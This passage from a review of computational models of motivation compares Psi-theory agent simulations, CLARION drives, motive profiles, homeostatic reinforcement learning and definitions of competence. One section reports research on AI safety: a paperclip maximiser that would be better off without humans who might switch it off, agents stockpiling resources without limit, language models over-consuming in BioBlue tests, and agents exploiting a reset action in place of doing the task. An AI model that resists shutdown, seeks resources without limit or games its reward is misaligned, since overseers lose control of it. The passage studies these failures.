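| Exchange information | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Relationships then change these numbers. Each agent keeps a social score $s$, from −1 to 1, for every agent it has met. The simulation multiplies the affiliation payoff of a social plan by $1 + s$, so an agent gains more affiliation from being kind to a friend and loses more from harming one. It multiplies the certainty payoff of an attack by $-s^3$, on the reasoning that a fight with an enemy confirms what the agent already believed, while a fight with a friend contradicts it. Volkmer and Alsabah say they chose these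 functions by intuition, without direct support from psychological research.

Teammates start with a score of about 0.75. Members of the other team start at about −0.9 in one scenario and −0.5 in another. A successful attack then pays:

| Target | Affiliation | Certainty | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate (0.75) | −0.44 | −0.15 | 0.35 |
| Outsider, mild hostility (−0.5) | −0.13 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
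| Outsider, strong hostility (−0.9) | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

Most of what happened in the simulation follows from these two tables.

### Three scenarios

Each scenario had nine runs, from three pairs of teams and three random seeds.

In the first scenario there was only one team. Some teams began by exploring and others by attacking their neighbours. According to Volkmer and Alsabah, the explorers were short of both certainty and competence, while the attackers were short only of competence and chose the plan that gave the most of it. The plans' scores support this explanation. For an agent with a competence gap of 0.5 and every other need met, attacking a teammate scores $0.5 \times 0.35 = 0.175$ and exploring scores 0.125. If the agent also has a certainty gap of more than about 0.11, exploring scores higher.

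The affiliation penalty of −0.44 was larger than anything the attackers stood to gain, but it didn't stop them because step 1 counts a fully met need as zero. Whatever a plan would do to that need, good or bad, then also counts as zero. An agent with a full affiliation tank gives no weight to losing a friend, and an agent in perfect health gives no weight to being hit back. The penalties affect the ranking only after the fight has emptied the tanks. Attacks then became rare, and many agents turned to healing the injured, which raises affiliation. A better rule would calculate how large each gap would be after the plan. People do something like this; otherwise, a woman who felt well loved would have no reason to avoid insulting Ana.

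Later in these runs, the agents settled into pairs. Two friends exchanged information near a food source until one got hungry, then ate together or nearby and started again. Exchanging information helps meet all three of the needs that food leaves unmet, and the benefit is greater with a close friend. An exchange with an agent whose social score is 0.75 gives 0.35 of affiliation, compared with 0.20 from an agent with a neutral score. Every friendly exchange raises the score by 0.1, so an agent's best friend becomes an increasingly good choice of partner.

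Occasionally a third agent tried to join a pair. Each rejection lowered its certainty and competence, and after enough rejections it might attack. Volkmer and Alsabah interpret this as a mixture of frustration and envy. But the agents have no variable for either emotion, and low competence combined with a high reward for attacking is enough to explain the behaviour.

The second scenario added another team, with strong hostility between the two. Fighting within teams still happened early on, but after the teams met, most attacks were on outsiders. The payoffs make this almost inevitable, since attacking an outsider raises an agent's certainty and barely lowers its affiliation. Volkmer and Alsabah were surprised by how little fighting there was. A handful of agents did most of it, and pairs from opposing teams often carried on with their own activities near each other.

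In four of the nine runs, agents also socialised across team lines. Typically, a lonely agent met an outsider when no teammate was in sight. Their first exchange gave only about 0.02 of affiliation, but each exchange improved the relationship, so the next one gave more. In one run, Denica and Marlayna, from opposing teams, formed a strong friendship. When an agent lacked certainty and competence even more than company, it attacked or moved on instead.

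Hostility was milder in the third scenario. A first exchange with an outsider now yielded about 0.10, five times as much as before, and attacking an outsider was less rewarding. Fights became less common, and in every run some agents from opposing teams came to interact on good terms.

Volkmer and Alsabah report that adding a second team strengthened relationships within each team. They attribute this to agents moving around more to find food and avoid enemies, which broke up the pairs. But the second team also doubled the number of agents on the map, and twenty friendly agents competing for food might have moved around just as much. A run with a second, friendly team would show whether hostility contributed to the effect.

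They also suggest that boundaries between the teams softened, because the social scores between the teams drifted towards zero. That drift comes from a forgetting rule, which multiplies every negative social score by 0.9992 at each time step. Over a 5,000-step run, the rule turns a score of −0.9 into about −0.016 even if the two agents never meet again.

### What may satisfy a need

These agents had a need for competence, not violence, but the assigned payoffs made a successful attack the best way to meet it. For an agent lacking only competence, exploring would have ranked first if the payoff for a successful attack had been 0.20 instead of 0.35. Choosing sensible needs is therefore not enough, because an agent will pursue whatever the design counts as satisfying them.

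This is hard to fix within Psi theory, where any success adds to competence, including a well-aimed blow or an argument won by bullying. The designer could write exceptions for harmful acts, but would have to think of them in advance. Making such acts deplete other needs more would help only if the agent counted losses to needs that are currently met, which it doesn't do under this rule. A set point for competence that agents can reach would also help. In the simulation, the set point for competence is 1, while those for energy, affiliation and certainty are about 0.8. The competence tank also leaks at every step, so an agent is almost always somewhat short of competence.

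The simulation is better evidence about ranking than about where goals come from, because the only plans the agents add for themselves are return trips to places where they found food. Volkmer and Alsabah also didn't compare their agents with people, so the friendships and feuds show what the rule can produce, but the rule may not describe humans accurately.

### CLARION: hunger and the smell of bread

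Someone who isn't especially hungry may become so when she walks past a bakery. The Psi agents handle this with an urgency bonus, but Ron Sun's cognitive architecture CLARION builds it into the strength of the urge, which it calls a drive. Wilson, Helie and Sun, in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, give the general form as

$$\text{drive strength} = \text{gain} \times \text{stimulus} \times \text{deficit} + \text{baseline}$$

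The deficit is internal, such as an empty stomach, and the stimulus is how relevant the present situation is to the drive. The gain and baseline vary between drives and can vary between people. The idea of multiplying an internal state by an external incentive goes back at least to Frederick Toates's 1986 theory. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* illustrates this theory with thirst and the availability of water.

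Pure multiplication has an obvious problem. If there is no food in sight, the stimulus is zero, and a starving agent has no reason to look for any. Wilson and colleagues therefore use a different version for food:

$$\text{food drive} = 0.95 \times \max(0.30 \times \text{deficit},\ \text{stimulus} \times \text{deficit})$$

With a deficit of 0.6, the drive is 0.17 when no food is around and 0.51 at the bakery, where the stimulus is 0.9. With no deficit, the drive is zero however strong the stimulus. An urgency bonus, by contrast, can make an agent pick up food when it isn't hungry, which is useful if it can store the food for later.

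For affiliation, the gain is 0.50 and the baseline is 0.20, so a person whose need for company is fully satisfied still has an affiliation drive of 0.20. In the tank model, by contrast, a full tank produces no urge.

CLARION has a longer list of needs than Volkmer and Alsabah's agents. It includes food, water, sleep, reproduction and avoiding danger, plus eleven mostly social drives, such as affiliation, power, achievement, fairness, honour and curiosity. Several drives can be active at once, but the agent pursues one explicit goal at a time. *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture* describes drives as implicit and able to generate explicit goals as the agent deals with different situations.

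To choose a goal, the architecture adds up the support from every drive:

$$\text{goal score} = \sum_{\text{drives}} \text{relevance of goal to drive} \times \text{drive strength}$$

Relevance measures how well the goal has satisfied that drive in the past. Suppose the woman with the free afternoon has an affiliation drive of 0.56 and an achievement drive of 0.28. Dinner with Ana has a relevance of 0.8 to affiliation and none to achievement, so it scores 0.45. Practising a duet with Ana has a relevance of 0.6 to both, so it scores 0.50 and wins. Wilson and colleagues also describe a winner-take-all method, in which the strongest drive alone determines the goal. Under that method she would choose dinner, because it is more relevant to affiliation than the duet is.

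They prefer adding up the drives because it allows for compromises like the duet. Volkmer and Alsabah's rule also sums across needs, which is why exchanging information was so popular. Neuroscientists can't yet say which method is closer to the truth. Prescott and Jimenez-Rodriguez write in *Understanding the layered brain architecture for motivation* (2025) that how the mammalian brain resolves conflicts between motivational systems "remains mysterious".

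The two models also use the same method to stop an agent from dithering between goals. CLARION gives the current goal a bonus. If the bonus is 0.02, another goal has to score more than 0.02 above the current goal to replace it, exactly as in the simulated society.

CLARION's main contribution to the question of where goals come from is its derived drives. An agent acquires these while satisfying its built-in drives, through conditioning or instructions from someone else. None of the needs in Psi theory accounts for collecting the nuggets on the island, but in CLARION an experimenter's request could create a derived drive to collect them. Calling this a derived drive still doesn't explain why a person takes on some requests and ignores others.

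Schaat, Doblhammer and Dietrich, in *A Multi-level Model of Motivations and Valuations for Cognitive Agents*, object to mixing the deficit and the stimulus so early. In their model, which draws on Freud, the agent first ranks objects by how well they satisfied a bodily need in the past, whether or not it can reach them, and only later considers what is available. They argue that this order is more flexible. It lets an agent keep wanting something out of reach, as people do, although CLARION's floor for hunger achieves some of this more simply.

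One simulation tested how much the gains matter. It started with 120 CLARION agents on a grid of 40,000 squares, of which 1,200, 2,400 or 3,600 held food. The agents had drives for food, reproduction and honour, and they could put part of their food into a common store. Agents with a lower gain for food generally died sooner. A lower gain for honour helped agents survive where food was plentiful, but the gains made little difference where food was scarce, because all the agents had to concentrate on food.

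That last result is useful for anyone inferring motives from behaviour, because two agents with very different priorities can behave alike in a harsh environment and differ only when conditions are easier. The main result is less informative, because an agent that cares more about food would live longer under almost any model of motivation.

### Motive profiles: how hard a goal should be

So far, a better chance of success has always made a goal more attractive or left it unchanged. People don't always behave like that. A good chess player may turn down an easy game, and some people buy lottery tickets.

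In *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation* (2013), Kathryn Merrick and Kamran Shafi model motivation with the three needs that McClelland used: achievement, affiliation and power. They link each need to a preferred level of incentive, meaning how much a goal offers, and assume that goals with a high incentive are usually harder to reach. People with a strong achievement motive prefer moderate incentives, and people with a strong power motive prefer high ones. People with a strong affiliation motive prefer low ones because these keep them out of public competition and conflict.

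The model represents each preference as a hump-shaped curve. Arukgoda, Lakshika and colleagues, in *Artificial Agents Inspired by Human Motivation Psychology for Teamwork in Hazardous Environments*, give the formula as

$$T(I) = \frac{S}{1 + e^{-\rho^{+}(I - M^{+})}} - \frac{S}{1 + e^{-\rho^{-}(I - M^{-})}}$$

$T$ is the tendency to choose a goal with incentive $I$, and $S$ is the strength of the motive. The first term is an S-shaped curve that rises around $M^{+}$, where the goal becomes worth pursuing. The second term, which is subtracted from the first, is another S-shaped curve that rises around $M^{-}$, where the attraction fades. The two values of $\rho$ set how steep the curves are. The result is a hump-shaped curve, and an agent with mixed motives adds up three of them.

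Suppose that incentive is simply one minus the chance of success, every motive has a strength of 1 and both slopes are 20. Put the affiliation hump between 0.1 and 0.3, the achievement hump between 0.4 and 0.6, and the power hump between 0.7 and 0.9. Three agents then score the same three goals like this:

| Chance of success | Affiliation | Achievement | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
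| 50% | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |

Each agent has a different favourite, although they all agree about the odds.

Merrick, in *A Computational Model of Achievement Motivation for Artificial Agents*, compared such curves with an experiment that John Atkinson and George Litwin published in 1960. They had 45 people throw rings at a peg, ten times each, from any distance up to 15 feet. They also measured how strongly each person was drawn to success and how strongly each one avoided failure, and sorted people into four groups. Merrick built agents to match each group. These are the percentages choosing easy, moderate and hard distances:

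| Drawn to success / avoids failure | People | Merrick's agents |
|---|---|---|
| High / low | 11, 82, 7 | 14, 76, 10 |
| High / high | 26, 60, 14 | 22, 68, 10 |
| Low / low | 18, 58, 24 | 12, 57, 32 |
| Low / high | 32, 48, 20 | 33, 52, 15 |

None of the twelve differences was statistically significant. An earlier model by Simkins and colleagues differed from people in five of the twelve categories. Atkinson's own formula did worst, with every agent choosing a moderate distance. It multiplies the difference between the two motives by $P(1-P)$, which is highest when $P$, the chance of success, is 0.5.

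The test somewhat disadvantaged Atkinson's formula, because Merrick gave all the agents using it a stronger attraction to success than fear of failure, even in the group that was supposed to be fearful. When fear is stronger, the formula gives its lowest value at a 0.5 probability of success, so agents choose the extremes. That wouldn't have matched people either, since about half of the fearful group chose moderate distances, but a mixture of the two kinds of agent might have come closer.

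The close fit of the new curves is also weak evidence, because Merrick chose sixteen parameter ranges, four for each of the four groups, to match a table with only eight independent percentages. The fit of Elkady's simulated players was weak evidence for the same reason.

Volkmer and Alsabah's rule can come close to Atkinson's formula. Suppose an agent's only unmet need is competence, nothing is urgent, and a success adds more competence the harder it was, in proportion to $1 - P$. The strength of the motive is then proportional to $(1-P)(n_c + P)$, which is highest at

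$$P = \frac{1 - n_c}{2}$$

When its competence tank is almost empty, an agent prefers throws with about an even chance of success. At a competence level of 0.6, it prefers throws that succeed only 20% of the time. Unlike a fixed profile, the amended rule therefore predicts that people will move back from the peg after a few successes and forward after a few misses. Atkinson and Litwin's ten throws per person would be enough for a first test of this prediction.

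### Same game, different ranking

A motive profile can change how an agent treats other agents, even if it has no concern for them. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each decide whether to stay silent or inform on the other. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both inform. Merrick and Shafi show that players with different preferred incentives perceive different payoffs in this game, and so may choose differently.

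For example, suppose a player gets 4 for informing on a silent partner, 3 if both stay silent, 2 if both inform, and 1 for staying silent while the partner informs. Suppose also that players like a payoff less the further it is from their preferred level. A player who prefers 4 still always informs. A player who prefers 3 does best by matching the partner, so joint silence becomes stable. A player who prefers 1 always stays silent, even if the partner always informs.

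The middle player looks cooperative and the last one looks selfless, but neither considers the partner's welfare, so the model is a doubtful account of affiliation. People who want company usually care whether the other person is pleased to see them, which is why approval fills the affiliation tank in Psi theory. A preference for small prizes captures the avoidance of conflict but not the desire for company.

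Arukgoda and colleagues simulated teams of twelve firefighters on a grid of 400 cells and gave each firefighter one dominant motive. Agents motivated by affiliation preferred low-risk goals with several colleagues nearby, those motivated by achievement preferred moderate-risk goals with one or two colleagues nearby, and those motivated by power preferred high-risk goals with nobody around. Two rules could override the motive. One made an agent deal with a fire right next to it. The other made it help a colleague, but applied only to tasks that needed teamwork.

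Arukgoda and colleagues tested 28 mixes of motives at five rates of fire spread, with 20,000 simulations for each mix. When fire spread slowly, teams made up entirely of affiliation agents saved the most. When it spread fast, the best teams combined achievement and power agents, with more achievement agents if the work needed cooperation. They conclude that a team's mix of motives should depend on the risk.

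However, the designers chose the significance score for each type of goal, from 1 for clearing fuel around a slow-burning tree to 13 for putting out a burning house. Affiliation agents prefer low scores, so they specialized in prevention, which works well when fires spread slowly. If clearing fuel had scored high, the power agents would have done it. The experiment shows that a team benefits from members who rank the same jobs differently, but the link between affiliation and prevention came from the designers' scores.

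A profile also stays the same however much the agent has achieved. A firefighter with a strong power motive is as keen to fight the twentieth house fire as the first. The Psi agents would by then have filled one tank and turned to another, which is closer to how people behave after a long day. The profiles describe lasting differences between people well enough, but they can't explain why people stop pursuing a need once they have satisfied it.

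## Needs with set points: reward as a return to balance

In Volkmer and Alsabah's simulation, an agent with plenty of company gave no weight to losing a friend, because the rule used only the size of each gap before the plan was carried out. Homeostatic reinforcement learning also takes into account how large the gap will be afterwards. It is named after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. The agent receives a reward when an event brings it closer to its set points and a penalty when an event takes it further away. The designer no longer has to set the reward for a meal, because that depends on how hungry the agent is.

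The idea goes back to Clark Hull, whose drive-reduction theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. Hull held that a bodily need produces a drive, and that animals learn whatever behaviour reduces that drive. Critics pointed out that the theory didn't explain why people work for money, which doesn't reduce hunger by itself, or why animals eat and drink before they run short of food or water. It also didn't explain why animals don't find food injected into a vein rewarding, even though it reduces their need for food.

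In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) tried to repair the theory by turning it into a reward function for a learning algorithm.

### Drive as a distance

They define the drive as the distance between the agent's state and its set points:

$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

Here $h_i$ is the present level of need $i$, $h_i^*$ is its set point, and $n$ and $m$ control the shape of the curve. The reward for an event is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

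With a single need and $n$ twice $m$, the drive is the squared gap. Suppose the set point for food is 10. An agent at 6 has a drive of 16. Two units of food take it to 8, where the drive is 4, so the reward is 12. The same food takes an agent at 9 past the set point to 11, where its drive is still 1, so the reward is 0. For an agent at 10, the food raises the drive from 0 to 4, so the reward is −4.

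In general, $k$ units of food are worth $2 \times \text{gap} \times k - k^2$. The first term multiplies an internal deficit by an external incentive, much as CLARION does. The second makes a large enough meal unpleasant.

Suppose the agent also needs water, again with a set point of 10. At 6 for food and 9 for water, it will choose two units of food over two units of water. After two such meals it reaches its set point for food, and another meal would be worth −4. If its water level has meanwhile fallen to 8, two units of water are worth 4, so it drinks. The changes in its food and water levels have reordered its priorities without any change to its set points or reward function.

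The choice of $n$ and $m$ also determines whether one need affects the value of satisfying another. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, an agent whose food level is 4 below the set point gets a reward of 12 from two units of food if it isn't thirsty. If its water level is also 6 below the set point, the same food is worth only about 3.2. Keramati and Gutkin consider this realistic, since hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and few people play chess when hungry. With a sum of squares ($n = 2$, $m = 1$), thirst would have no effect on the value of food.

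### Why seeking reward keeps the agent in balance

Keramati and Gutkin prove that, for routes that end at the set point, the policy that collects the most reward is also the one that keeps the agent closest to balance. If the agent discounts each later step by a factor $\gamma$ below 1, then

$$\text{total reward} = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\times\text{total drive along the way}$$

where both totals are discounted. The starting drive $D_0$ is fixed, so the only way to collect more reward is to spend less time far from the set point.

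Suppose an agent starts 4 units below its set point. One route shrinks the gap to 2 and then to 0, which earns 12 and then 4. Another widens it to 6 before closing it, which earns −20 and then 36. Without discounting, both routes earn 16 in total, so the agent would have no reason to avoid the detour. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route is worth 15.6 and the detour 12.4. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this may be why animals discount the future.

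The theory also answers the objections to Hull. Reinforcement learning passes the value of food back to whatever predicts it, which explains the appeal of money. The theory can also explain why animals act before they are in need. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, showing that they had learned to warm up in advance. Simulated agents learned the same response because warming up kept them closer to the set point over the whole day.

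As for injected food, Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals use taste to estimate how much a meal will reduce the drive. This fits an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for water delivered straight to the stomach. The proposal also allows for mistakes. If a delicious meal of size $k$ adds a bonus $T$ to the reward, the squared version of the model behaves as if its set point were higher by $T/2k$. A bonus of 8 on a two-unit meal moves the effective set point from 10 to 12, and the agent overeats.

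These simulations mostly reproduce what psychologists already knew. The model also predicts that a very large portion should be less rewarding than a moderate one. This is a sharper test, because older models predict that reward keeps rising with portion size.

### Needs against pleasure

Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*, studied what happens when an agent likes things that don't meet its needs. Despite the title, the robots were simulated. Each moved around a 20-by-20 grid with a single need, energy, which had a set point of 30 on a battery that held 50. Agents with slow, regular and fast metabolisms used 0.1, 1 and 3 units per step. The grid had four charging stations:

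| Station | Charge per step, equal version | Charge per step, varied version | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Twelve experiments covered every combination of three metabolisms, two versions of the grid, and rewards with or without pleasure. Each ran for 25,000 training episodes. The reward differed from Keramati and Gutkin's. At every step, the agent lost one point for each unit below the set point or half a point for each unit above it, and gained one point for being in balance.

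The fast agents ignored pleasure. They went to the nearest station with equal charging and to B with varied charging. With equal charging, the regular agent spent most time at C, then A, then B, matching the order of their pleasure values. With varied charging, the regular agent favoured B and C, while the slow agent divided its time between A, which suited its low consumption, and C.

Berto and colleagues conclude that pleasure stops mattering when survival is at risk, which would be a Maslow-like order of needs that nobody programmed. But the fast agent had little choice, because it could survive only ten steps from the set point without charging, and in the varied version only B supplied more energy than it used.

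The slow agent in the equal version probably just learned badly. Its rewards fell during training, most of which it spent at C. Berto and colleagues say it preferred pleasure to balance, but if it stayed at C until the battery was full, each step there earned 4 points for pleasure and lost 10 for being 20 units above the set point, a total of −6. Staying in balance away from the stations would have earned it 1 per step.

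### One learner per need

An agent with several needs can learn from a single reward that combines them, or it can have a separate learner for each need and combine their recommendations when it acts. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared the two designs in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*.

The agents had four needs, each with a set point of 5 and a level that started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 per step. The resource for each need was most plentiful in a different part of a grid, so an agent that stayed near one resource would run short of the others. Each agent learned over a single life of 30,000 steps. In the modular design, four networks each learned from one need and estimated the value of every move. The agent added these estimates and chose the move with the highest total. The single learner used one larger network with as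 many parameters as the four combined.

Reinforcement learners usually have to act at random for a while to find out what their environment contains. Dulberg and colleagues varied this period from 1 step to 10,000. The single learner did better with longer periods, while the modular agent matched or beat the best single learners with only one step. They attribute this to the modular agent's learners exploring for each other. When the water learner has more influence over the agent's actions, the food learner gets experience of places that its own values would not have led the agent to.

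Halfway through another run, the researchers fixed the fourth need at 20, far above its set point, and the agent could not change it. The modular agent kept the other three needs in balance, but the single learner did not and showed no clear recovery. A follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found that modular agents also performed well as the number of needs grew.

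However, the 2022 comparison changed the reward as well as the number of learners. Dulberg and colleagues used $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, so in the single learner a large gap in one need reduced the value of meeting the others. If all other needs are at their set points, closing one need's gap from 2 to 1 earns 3. With the fourth need stuck 15 units from its set point, the same change earns about 0.03 under their printed formula. The single learner therefore gained almost nothing by looking after the needs it could still meet, while the separate learners' rewards were unaffected. A single learner with a plain sum of squares would be a fairer comparison.

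The same calculation shows a risk in the effect that Keramati and Gutkin consider realistic. Concentrating on an urgent need helps an agent, but if that need cannot be met, the agent may neglect everything else.

The brain may use something like the modular design. Millidge, Song and colleagues propose in *Reward Bases* that a circuit in the basal ganglia learns about each type of reward separately, then combines what it has learned according to the body's state. An animal that suddenly became thirsty could then change its priorities without relearning where anything is.

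### Can a satisfied agent still want more?

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) illustrates what can go wrong with a single goal using the familiar example of an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI would do better without humans, who might switch it off. Some researchers hope that set points would prevent this. An agent that wants 100 paperclips gains nothing from the 101st, and if it has other needs, time spent on paperclips leaves those unmet. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* argues that this approach would help with alignment and safety.

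An agent with set points may still gather resources without end to make sure they stay met. Suppose an agent is at its set point but has a 10% chance of a failed delivery that would leave it 4 units short. If loss is the squared distance from the set point, the expected loss is 0.1 × 16 = 1.6. If each warehouse halves the remaining risk, the first reduces the expected loss by 0.8, the second by 0.4 and the third by 0.2. The reduction never reaches zero, so an agent that loses nothing by building warehouses will keep building them. Stockpiling is worthwhile because the agent can act before a need arises, the same ability that improved on Hull's theory.

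One reply is to penalize the agent for acquiring resources. If each warehouse carries a penalty of 0.3, the agent stops after two. Another is to limit how much the agent values the stockpile itself. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) recommends set points for final goals such as bodily needs, and diminishing returns for things useful as means. Diminishing returns slow accumulation but don't necessarily stop it, because a reward that follows, for example, the logarithm of the stockpile keeps growing as the stockpile does. A set point for the stockpile would be a firmer limit.

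Both replies get weaker as an agent becomes more capable. An agent that can build warehouses with little effort will build more of them, unless its reward also accounts for the harm to everyone else, which a designer would have to anticipate. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes causes catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. A reward based on fixed set points is still a fixed objective about outcomes, so satiable needs alone don't obviously avoid the problem. Their remedy is to limit the agent's capabilities.

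### Learners that fail to stay in balance

Even if the best policy is harmless, an agent may not learn it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this on a small grid where an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent had needs to see new views, grasp things and open things, and all three grew over time. The reward was the fall in drive, so it could never total more than the starting drive, 0.75 per episode. Reaching the goal earned a separate reward.

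Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that instantly reset all three needs. Agents without it learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs, but agents with it did so in only 2. In a second task, adding the reset reduced the number of successful runs from 20 out of 20 to none. The agents with the reset collected at least 93% of the maximum reward from their needs, but less than half of what they could have collected by using the reset once or twice and also reaching the goal.

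The cap therefore limited reward, but it didn't keep the agents on task. Metoyer's untested explanation is that random behaviour already kept their needs low. An agent choosing among seven actions at random would press the reset about 91 times in a full episode. With its needs kept low, it would have little to learn from except the rare reward for reaching the goal.

Penalizing the reset helped, which partly supports the first reply to the stockpiling objection. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 runs learned the task, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did.

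Many agents without the reset failed differently when their needs grew quickly, picking up and dropping the key over and over. This kept the need to grasp low but left the other two near their maximum, and it brought far less reward than solving the task would have. At a growth rate of 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 runs ended this way, compared with none at 1/160. This behavior didn't last in the second task.

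Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö had earlier proposed gridworld tests of whether learning agents can handle bounded goals. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose removed the grid and tested two language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. At each step the model read the current levels and its latest rewards, then replied with how much to consume. There were four tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps per model:

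- **One need.** The level drifts by a random amount between −5 and 3. Each unit consumed earns 1 point, but if the level is more than 10 from its target, the model loses 10 points for every unit of distance.
- **Two needs.** The model does the same for two independent levels at once.
- **A renewable resource.** The stock regrows faster when the model leaves more of it, up to a limit of 20.
- **Two goods with diminishing returns.** The model can collect at most 10 units in total per step and loses points for letting the two totals drift apart.

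The models had little to gain from excess. In the first task, a level 11 above target brings a penalty of 110 points at every step, far more than a few extra units earn. In the third, a model can sustainably harvest five units a step, but taking everything leaves one unit for the next step.

Many runs went wrong after tens of good steps, even though the models still had plenty of room in their context windows. Some models consumed ever larger amounts, some pursued one quantity and neglected the other, and some fell into repetitive cycles. The models could wait when waiting was best if they had only one need, but they struggled to do so with two, even though the needs didn't affect each other.

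Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimisation. They also suggest a simpler cause, that the models copied their own earlier replies. A model that keeps repeating "consume 5" will overshoot its target even if it isn't maximising anything. The tasks don't require memory of earlier steps, so an experimenter could test this by deleting the history. If the failures disappeared, copying would be the better explanation. The two models are old and small, and later ones may do better.

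### Who chooses the set points?

In all these experiments, the designer chose the set points. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals' set points evolved, which doesn't help someone building a robot. *BioBlue* and some conversational agents with explicit needs use a target band instead of a single value. This makes the exact number less important, but someone still has to choose the band's edges.

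An agent could adjust its own set points from experience, but this might undo the safety benefit. Keramati and Gutkin propose that rising set points could explain drug tolerance and addiction. If an agent's target for social contact rises each time the agent reaches it, the need never stays satisfied. The designer would have to limit how far a set point can move.

It is also unclear how much of human motivation works like this. Keramati and Gutkin restrict their theory to rewards that a bodily system regulates, and leave social rewards and novelty as an open problem. Psi theory models affiliation and certainty as tanks, and so assumes that such needs work in the same way as bodily ones.

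Set-point models can accommodate long-term plans because reinforcement learning can pass the value of a meal back to a farmer's decision to sow in spring. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies this approach to eating over long periods. Aims that grow as people achieve them are harder to explain. The woman who has been stuck on a piano piece for a month may be satisfied for the evening once she can play it, but she will probably then want to learn a harder one. A set point could describe how much success she needs this week, but it is difficult to name a level of skill beyond which she would rather not improve.

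## Competence: four definitions and their formulas

Self-determination theory uses a single need, competence, to explain people who want quite different things. One pianist wants a harder piece as soon as she has learned the last one, while another plays the same three easy pieces every evening because they go well.

Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Self-Determination Theory via computational modelling*, read the theory's main books from 1985 to 2017 and its most widely used questionnaires. They found that "competence" covers several experiences that need not occur together. A 2024 draft of their analysis listed four:

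- Causing effects, or "effectance": seeing that one's action changed something, even by accident.
- Using a skill: finding a chance to use an ability, or noticing that one is using it.
- Performing well: succeeding at a task one meant to do.
- Growing: getting better at something, or adding a new skill.

The published version says "at least three" and no longer treats skill use as separate. In video games, players can have one of these experiences without another. Players of very difficult games report learning a lot while dying over and over, so they experience growth without performing well. Players who can't lose report high competence without learning much.

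Most items in the questionnaires are about performance, such as "I think I am pretty good at this activity". Of the three questionnaires that Deterding and colleagues examined, only one has an item about learning new skills, and none has an item about causing effects.

This matters because the theory also holds that people seek an "optimal challenge", and its authors have described that in conflicting ways. In 1985 they wrote that people prefer tasks with less than an even chance of success. By 2017 they were describing people who succeed at the vast majority of what they try. Deterding and colleagues show with a small model that the right level depends on the definition. If $s(t)$ is how well someone does on attempt $t$, her satisfaction is

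$$C(t) = s(t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad C(t) = s(t) - s(t-1)$$

for performance and growth respectively. Suppose each attempt closes a tenth of the gap to perfection, which is roughly how their learning curve begins. A task that starts at 0.1 goes to 0.19, and one that starts at 0.5 goes to 0.55. The easier task gives more satisfaction as performance (0.55 against 0.19), but the harder one gives more as growth (0.09 against 0.05).

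The advantage of the hardest task depends on the assumption that people learn every task at the same rate. If each attempt at the hardest task closed only a hundredth of the gap, it would yield 0.009, less than the moderate task.

The distinction may explain an old puzzle about why many people choose very hard games, even though people report feeling more competent as tasks get easier. Deterding and colleagues suggest that the questionnaires measure performance, while the choice of games reflects growth. A newer questionnaire for video games aims to measure both, so researchers could use it to test this explanation.

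### Turning the definitions into rewards

*Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, by Erik Lintunen and colleagues, matches each definition to existing rewards from reinforcement-learning research.

For causing effects they chose RIDE, short for Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration:

$$R = \frac{\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\rVert}{\sqrt{N(s_{t+1})}}$$

Here $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ are the situations before and after an action, and $\phi$ is a learned summary of each. The agent learns to leave out of the summary whatever its actions can't influence, so it gets no reward for passing traffic. $N$ is the number of times the agent has been in the new situation. A change that earns a reward of 10 the first time earns 5 the fourth time and 1 the hundredth. Robert White, whose work on effectance is a basis for self-determination theory, also tied effectance to novelty, although recent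 texts on the theory don't require novelty.

For using a skill, the agent needs some way of telling its skills apart. In Variational Intrinsic Control, or VIC, each skill has a label $g$, and a second network tries to guess the label from the situations in which the agent started and finished. The reward is

$$R = \log q(g \mid s_0, s_t) - \log p(g \mid s_0)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and $p$ is how likely the agent was to choose that skill in the first place. With four equally likely skills and a correct, certain guess, the reward is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If two of the skills finish in the same place, the network can only toss a coin between them, and each earns 1 bit. The agent therefore does best with skills that have different results. It also becomes more likely to choose skills that earned a high reward from the same starting point, so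 it learns when each one is worth using.

DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") is simpler. Its network guesses at every step from the present situation alone, and apart from a constant the reward is

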